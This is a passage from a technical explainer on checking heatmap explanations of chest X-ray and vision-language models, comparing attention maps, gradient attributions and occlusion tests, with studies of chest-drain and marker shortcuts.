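Its average overlap was 37.9 percent, well above that of the tuned alternatives. It still scored 53.0 percent on ImaGenome with step-by-step answers. It also came first on Lingshu-7B, a medical model that Xiong and colleagues added as a check.

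Some of that lead comes from how well MedFocus fits the benchmark. Its 11 regions come from ImaGenome, whose boxes follow the same anatomy, so on that collection it chooses among shapes that resemble the correct answers. It picked a lung in most cases, so a fixed box around both lungs would be a useful control. On VinDr-CXR, where the expert boxes are much smaller, MedFocus only narrowly beat occlusion, 14.9 percent to 13.6 percent. Its clear lead on PadChest-GR is better evidence, because the regions do not come from that collection.

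The benchmark also contains only correct answers, so it can't show whether a map would expose a wrong one, which is when a doctor most needs a warning. The filter proves that the boxed region was necessary but not that it was the only evidence, so a map loses precision if it also highlights other evidence the model used. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Extending the test to CT or MRI would require an image editor that can reliably remove one finding from those scans.

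### Better results for gradients in late 2026

On photographs, gradient methods have done better. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about text in pictures. The researchers deleted the top eighth of the image according to each map and counted how many correct answers changed:

| Map | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Random | 8.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% |
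| Transformer-MM | 36.8% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% |
| AnswerMap | 53.4% |

Transformer-MM did about twice as well as the best attention layer. On another set of questions, about objects and their relations, deletion guided by Transformer-MM changed 17.1 percent of answers. Deletion guided by the best attention layer changed 3.0 percent, fewer than random deletion did. AnswerMap has the model check one strip of the image at a time for what the question is about. It uses neither attention nor gradients.

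Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B are more mixed. When they ranked only image tokens, AttnLRP beat attention rollout on deletion in all six of their benchmarks, but on insertion in just three. Their own method, VTRACE, beat both in every case without using gradients. It combines attention weights with value vectors and follows influence through the intermediate words. Attention's poor record may therefore be due as much to leaving out values and indirect paths as to lacking gradients.

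Averaging over heads may be another cause. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged all the heads in 11 layers, which could have obscured the signal from a few informative ones. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) instead selects heads by estimating how much a word's score would fall if each head could no longer attend to the image tokens that support it. The estimate uses the gradient through the softmax, which accounts for attention moving to other tokens. For the word "sheep" in one caption, WISH kept 71 of 1,024 heads and built the map from their gradients. Across six models, blocking the selected heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. The maps also outperformed existing ones in most comparisons.

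Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found almost no correlation (0.001) between the sharpness of an attention map and whether the answer was correct. Attention still matters in these models, however, since masking the top 30 percent of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points.

AnswerMap, VTRACE and WISH each outperformed the methods they were compared with in tests their own developers ran, but none of these tests focused on X-rays. A word on a street sign occupies one spot, and deleting that spot removes the answer, but fluid in the lungs can be visible across most of the chest, and a model may say "yes" even without it. Running Transformer-MM and WISH on MedGround-Bench, and scoring the heatmaps directly instead of as boxes, would show whether the gains carry over to medical models.

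## Reading an attention map and a gradient attribution together

With an ordinary image classifier, a developer can check a heatmap by changing the image or blocking part of it and watching the score. The developer can use both an attention map and a gradient attribution to choose where to test. The procedure below is for one prediction by a ViT-B/16 that scores 14 findings on a chest X-ray.

### A procedure for one prediction

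1. Fix the class and a rival. Suppose the class is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. "No pneumothorax" is useless as a rival in this network, because its score is the pneumothorax logit with the sign reversed and so is its gradient map. Another diagnosis that a doctor would consider, such as fluid around the lungs, is better. If the gradient maps for the two findings are nearly identical, they can't explain why one scored higher.

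2. Compute both maps on the same 14 by 14 grid of patches. A pixel-level gradient map has 256 values per patch, which the developer must add up. A patch with totals of +0.5 and −0.4 comes to 0.1 with signs and 0.9 without, so it is best to choose the rule before seeing the maps. Enlarging both maps to the size of the X-ray would turn 196 values into 50,176 and make any correlation look far more certain than it is.

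3. Compare the maps numerically as well as by eye. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, propose the share of top-ranked regions that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Two unrelated maps of 196 patches share about 2 of their top 20 patches by chance, an agreement of 0.10. Real maps may share more because both give high scores to the middle of every X-ray. A stricter baseline is the agreement between one patient's attention map and other patients' gradient maps.

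4. Hide the top patches of each map, separately and then together, and record the change in both class scores. Attention masking is the best default here. Repeat this with many random groups of patches of the same size and shape, taken from inside the body. If *r* of *n* random groups change the score more than the highlighted group does, then

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

5. Write down the result with the model version, class, layer, masking method and controls. "Hiding these 12 patches lowered the pneumothorax score more than any of 200 random groups did" is a sound entry. "The model recognized the collapsed lung" is not, because the same patches may contain something else.

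### How often explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work. Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

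Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on photographs, using a convolutional network. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and SHAP scored whole outlined regions, while the other two methods scored single pixels, so pixel noise may account for much of the difference. This is another reason to compare maps by patch.

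In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a model of criminal risk. Their most common reason for preferring one was the method's theory or publication date (33 percent), followed by a better match with intuition (32 percent). Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

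Choosing between the two maps by intuition is especially risky when a classifier uses a shortcut. If one map highlights the lung and the other a chest drain, a developer who trusts the map that looks sensible will ignore a sign that the classifier may be relying on the drain.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either map is wrong, because deleting any one of several sets of patches can be enough to lower the model's score. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had equal deletion scores but produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion.

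*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that their explanations agree more. That would spare developers some confusion, but agreement would then be worthless as a check because the training would have produced it.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Gradient-weighted attention contains the attention map as a factor, so the two will tend to agree whatever the gradients are. Suppose that the attention weights *a* and their gradients *g* are positive and completely unrelated. On a logarithmic scale the product is log *a* + log *g*, and its correlation with the attention map is

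$$\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2}}$$

where the σs are the standard deviations of log *a* and log *g*. If these are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If the attention weights vary twice as much, it is 0.89. A developer who sees a correlation of 0.7 between an attention map and a Transformer-MM map has therefore learned almost nothing from it. Strong disagreement would be more informative, because the gradients must have overridden the shared factor.

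Krishna and colleagues found the same kind of grouping among attribution methods in models of criminal risk. Input times gradient and integrated gradients, which both multiply by the input, agreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which don't, also agreed with each other, but agreement across the two pairs was poor.

A gradient method whose formula leaves out attention can still depend on the attention weights, so choosing one helps less than one might hope. In the small X-ray classifier described earlier, the gradient at each value vector includes that region's attention weight. Input times gradient at the value vectors therefore gives 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3, the same scores as gradient times attention. In a full network the two methods give different scores, but the gradient still passes back through the attention weights.

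Several maps can also fail together. Raw attention, gradient times attention and integrated gradients all failed when Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma, so agreement among the three would not have been a safeguard.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a radiologist has outlined the finding. Both maps may highlight it, both may miss it, or only one may find it.

If both maps highlight the finding, the network may well have used it. But a chest drain often ends in the same space as the trapped air, and a patch 2.5 centimetres wide can contain both. The network may also highlight that part of the chest in every patient, which the developer can check by looking at healthy patients' maps. To find out whether the network used the drain or the trapped air, the developer needs to edit one out of the X-ray and leave the other.

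Both maps may instead highlight a spot outside the radiologist's outline, such as the corner of the film. The network may be using a shortcut, such as a marker in that corner, or the outline may have left out real evidence, such as a heart pushed to one side. The spot could also be an artifact token in which the network stores information about the whole image. Replacing the pixels there with the same corner of another patient's X-ray should change the score if the network uses a marker, but not if it only uses the spot for storage. Blocking attention to that token only in the late layers should lower the score in the storage case too, because the network has already stored the information there.

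If only the attention map highlights the finding, the class token may be collecting information that matters for a different diagnosis. Hiding the finding would change that diagnosis's score and leave the pneumothorax score unchanged. If the pneumothorax score does fall, the gradient map has missed the finding's effect. A likely cause is that the score has levelled off, in which case integrated gradients may recover the finding. If neither score moves, the network may attend to the region without using it, or it may get the same evidence from another region, which hiding both regions together can reveal.

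The gradient map may also be the only one that highlights the finding. This is expected when a region gets little attention but has a large effect per unit of attention, like the lesion in the small classifier, and it can also happen when earlier layers have moved the evidence into other tokens. But a gradient map can highlight the right place without being faithful. In the foot-ulcer study by Asare and colleagues, Grad-CAM placed far more of its brightness on the wound than rollout did, yet scored slightly worse for faithfulness. The deciding test is again to hide the finding and compare the result with that of hiding random groups.

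### A collapsed lung and a chest drain

There is good evidence that pneumothorax classifiers can depend on chest drains. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a convolutional network trained on the US National Institutes of Health's X-ray collection. Its area under the curve was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80 percent of the positive test images had a drain, the overall figure of 0.87 hid the network's worse performance on patients without drains, who had not yet been treated.

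*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence against the explanation that drained lungs are easier to recognize because they collapsed further. Among its 677 patients with one collapsed lung, the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 centimetre in 40 percent of those with a chest tube and 41 percent of those without. One of the study's algorithms still scored 0.767 with tubes and 0.601 without. Performance also fell as the share of healthy controls with tubes rose, as expected if the algorithm treats a tube as a sign of disease.

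A later version, trained with the edge of the collapsed lung marked on every positive image, scored 0.892 and 0.831. The markings may have reduced the dependence on tubes, but Rueckel and colleagues also used different training images, some of them from the test hospital.

Now take a patient with a collapsed lung and a drain. All numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The attention map highlights the drain and the edge of the lung, while integrated gradients highlights mainly the drain. The developer masks 12 patches at a time:

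| Hidden patches | Pneumothorax logit | Probability | Logit for fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 | −1.0 |
| Edge of the lung | 1.7 | 0.85 | −1.0 |
| Drain | −0.4 | 0.40 | −1.1 |
| Edge and drain | −0.9 | 0.29 | −1.1 |
| Random groups, average | 1.9 | 0.87 | −1.0 |

If the random groups range from 1.6 to 2.2, hiding the edge alone has no detectable effect. Hiding the drain has a large effect and, with a threshold of 0.5, reverses the decision. The rival score barely changes, so this effect is not just general disruption of the network.

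The drain's patches also contain lung, so the developer should next copy a drain onto an X-ray with neither a drain nor a collapsed lung. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test on the metal markers in COVID-19 X-rays. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 on the positive image and rose by 13.85 on the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Their *p*-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's score as much and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show that the marker can have an enormous effect but not how often it does.

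To learn how often the drain matters, the developer needs four groups of patients: those with pneumothorax and a drain, those with only pneumothorax, those with only a drain, and those with neither. The informative comparison is between patients with only pneumothorax and patients with only a drain. Measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without drains can miss the shortcut, because the presence of a drain doesn't vary within either group.

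This may have affected the results of *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), which tested MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model with a convolutional image encoder. The area under the curve was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap may be falsely reassuring, because the healthy patients in each subgroup appear to have the same drain status as the sick ones. The drain labels are also doubtful. A classifier labelled the healthy patients and marked 46 percent of them as having a drain, compared with 13 percent of Rueckel and colleagues' controls. It also missed real drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found unlabelled drains in three.

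Hand-checked labels are therefore worth the effort, at least for a few hundred test images. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) released non-expert drain labels for part of CheXpert, a public X-ray collection. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used these labels to train a drain detector, then discarded every image for which the detector's prediction was uncertain.

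### Whether maps reveal shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the drain can test for that without a heatmap. Finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known shortcuts to see whether explanations would expose them. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and also tested stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts.

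The researchers then scored how closely each network's map of a tagged image matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. The clean networks had learned no shortcut, so their maps should have matched poorly.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
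| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but nearly as much when it didn't. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the clean network than for the one with the shortcut. A highlighted tag is only a reason to test whether the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues had sorted their networks with a simple test, adding the tag and checking whether the prediction switched to the tagged class. It switched more than 85 percent of the time in networks with the shortcut and less than 10 percent of the time in clean ones. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

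If a developer looks only at images without the tag, the maps can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably detect an unknown shortcut from such images. Their numbers are less clear, because the gradient maps still differed between the two hand networks, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts. But a developer with one trained network has no clean network to compare it with, and would not know that its maps looked unusual.

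Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network with a shortcut, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. The median with SmoothGrad was still 3 when the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts. Only people shown TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on concepts chosen in advance, rejected the network, with a median of 2. None of these experiments included attention maps or transformers.

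DeGrave and colleagues had more success on real X-rays. Their maps, made with expected gradients, highlighted the markers, the shoulders and the edges of the film. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. There were signs of trouble before the maps, since the classifiers had already lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, and earlier research had reported that networks use text on X-rays.

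Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem without heatmaps. A radiologist on their team read through the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. A simple clustering of the network's internal features showed the same pattern. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84 percent in the cluster with few. Wollek and colleagues' radiologists later noticed from heatmaps that a transformer was using chest tubes, so heatmaps can reveal this shortcut to people who know about it.

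Sun (2023) is more optimistic, reporting in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, reliably identified faulty models. *Attri-Net* (2024) combines the explanations for a whole class into one picture. When the researchers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, it was legible in the picture for that class. It also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, which the researchers had not tied to the tag. A printed tag suits this approach because it looks much the same on every film. Drains take a different path in each patient, so a combined picture would probably blur them.

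### Manipulated maps

Heatmaps can also be manipulated deliberately. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which imperceptible changes to the image altered saliency maps, and Krishna and colleagues cite work on "fairwashing", where misleading explanations make a biased model look fair. A vendor with a weak classifier has a motive to do this. Computing a second map offers limited protection, because anyone who can retrain the network can try to make both maps look right. Altering the image and watching the score is harder to evade because it doesn't rely on the map. It can still be vulnerable, as LIME and SHAP also work by altering the input, and Krishna and colleagues list both as vulnerable. A network that recognized greyed-out patches could behave well whenever they appeared. A buyer should therefore choose the test images and the kind of edit without telling the vendor.

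### When the pair adds something to an occlusion test

For a single patient, directly testing the classifier by hiding parts of the image is usually the better choice, because it measures their effect instead of estimating it. Hiding each of 196 patches in turn takes 196 runs of the classifier, and Nishankar and colleagues measured 11 seconds for occlusion on one image. If a radiologist has already pointed to a drain, one extra run with the drain hidden may be enough.

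Mapping 100,000 X-rays would take nearly 13 days at 11 seconds each, but only about 50 minutes with Grad-CAM at 0.03 seconds each. Developers can then sort the maps automatically instead of looking at them all. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes one such tool, SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps to reveal the different strategies a network has learned. If a group of maps were bright along the course of a tube, the developer could use occlusion to test whether the network relies on the tube.

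A developer can find a shortcut by inspecting a sample of maps by hand if the shortcut is common enough. If it affects 5 percent of images and always shows on the map, the developer needs 59 randomly chosen maps for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 1 percent, the developer needs 299.

Pixel-level gradients can also show more detail than patch occlusion or an attention map. A chest drain is about a centimetre wide or less, so it fills only part of a patch. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM highlighted mostly the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the film. The researchers call these possible shortcuts. The maps alone can't confirm this, but erasing a wire and running the network again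 would show whether the wire affected the prediction.
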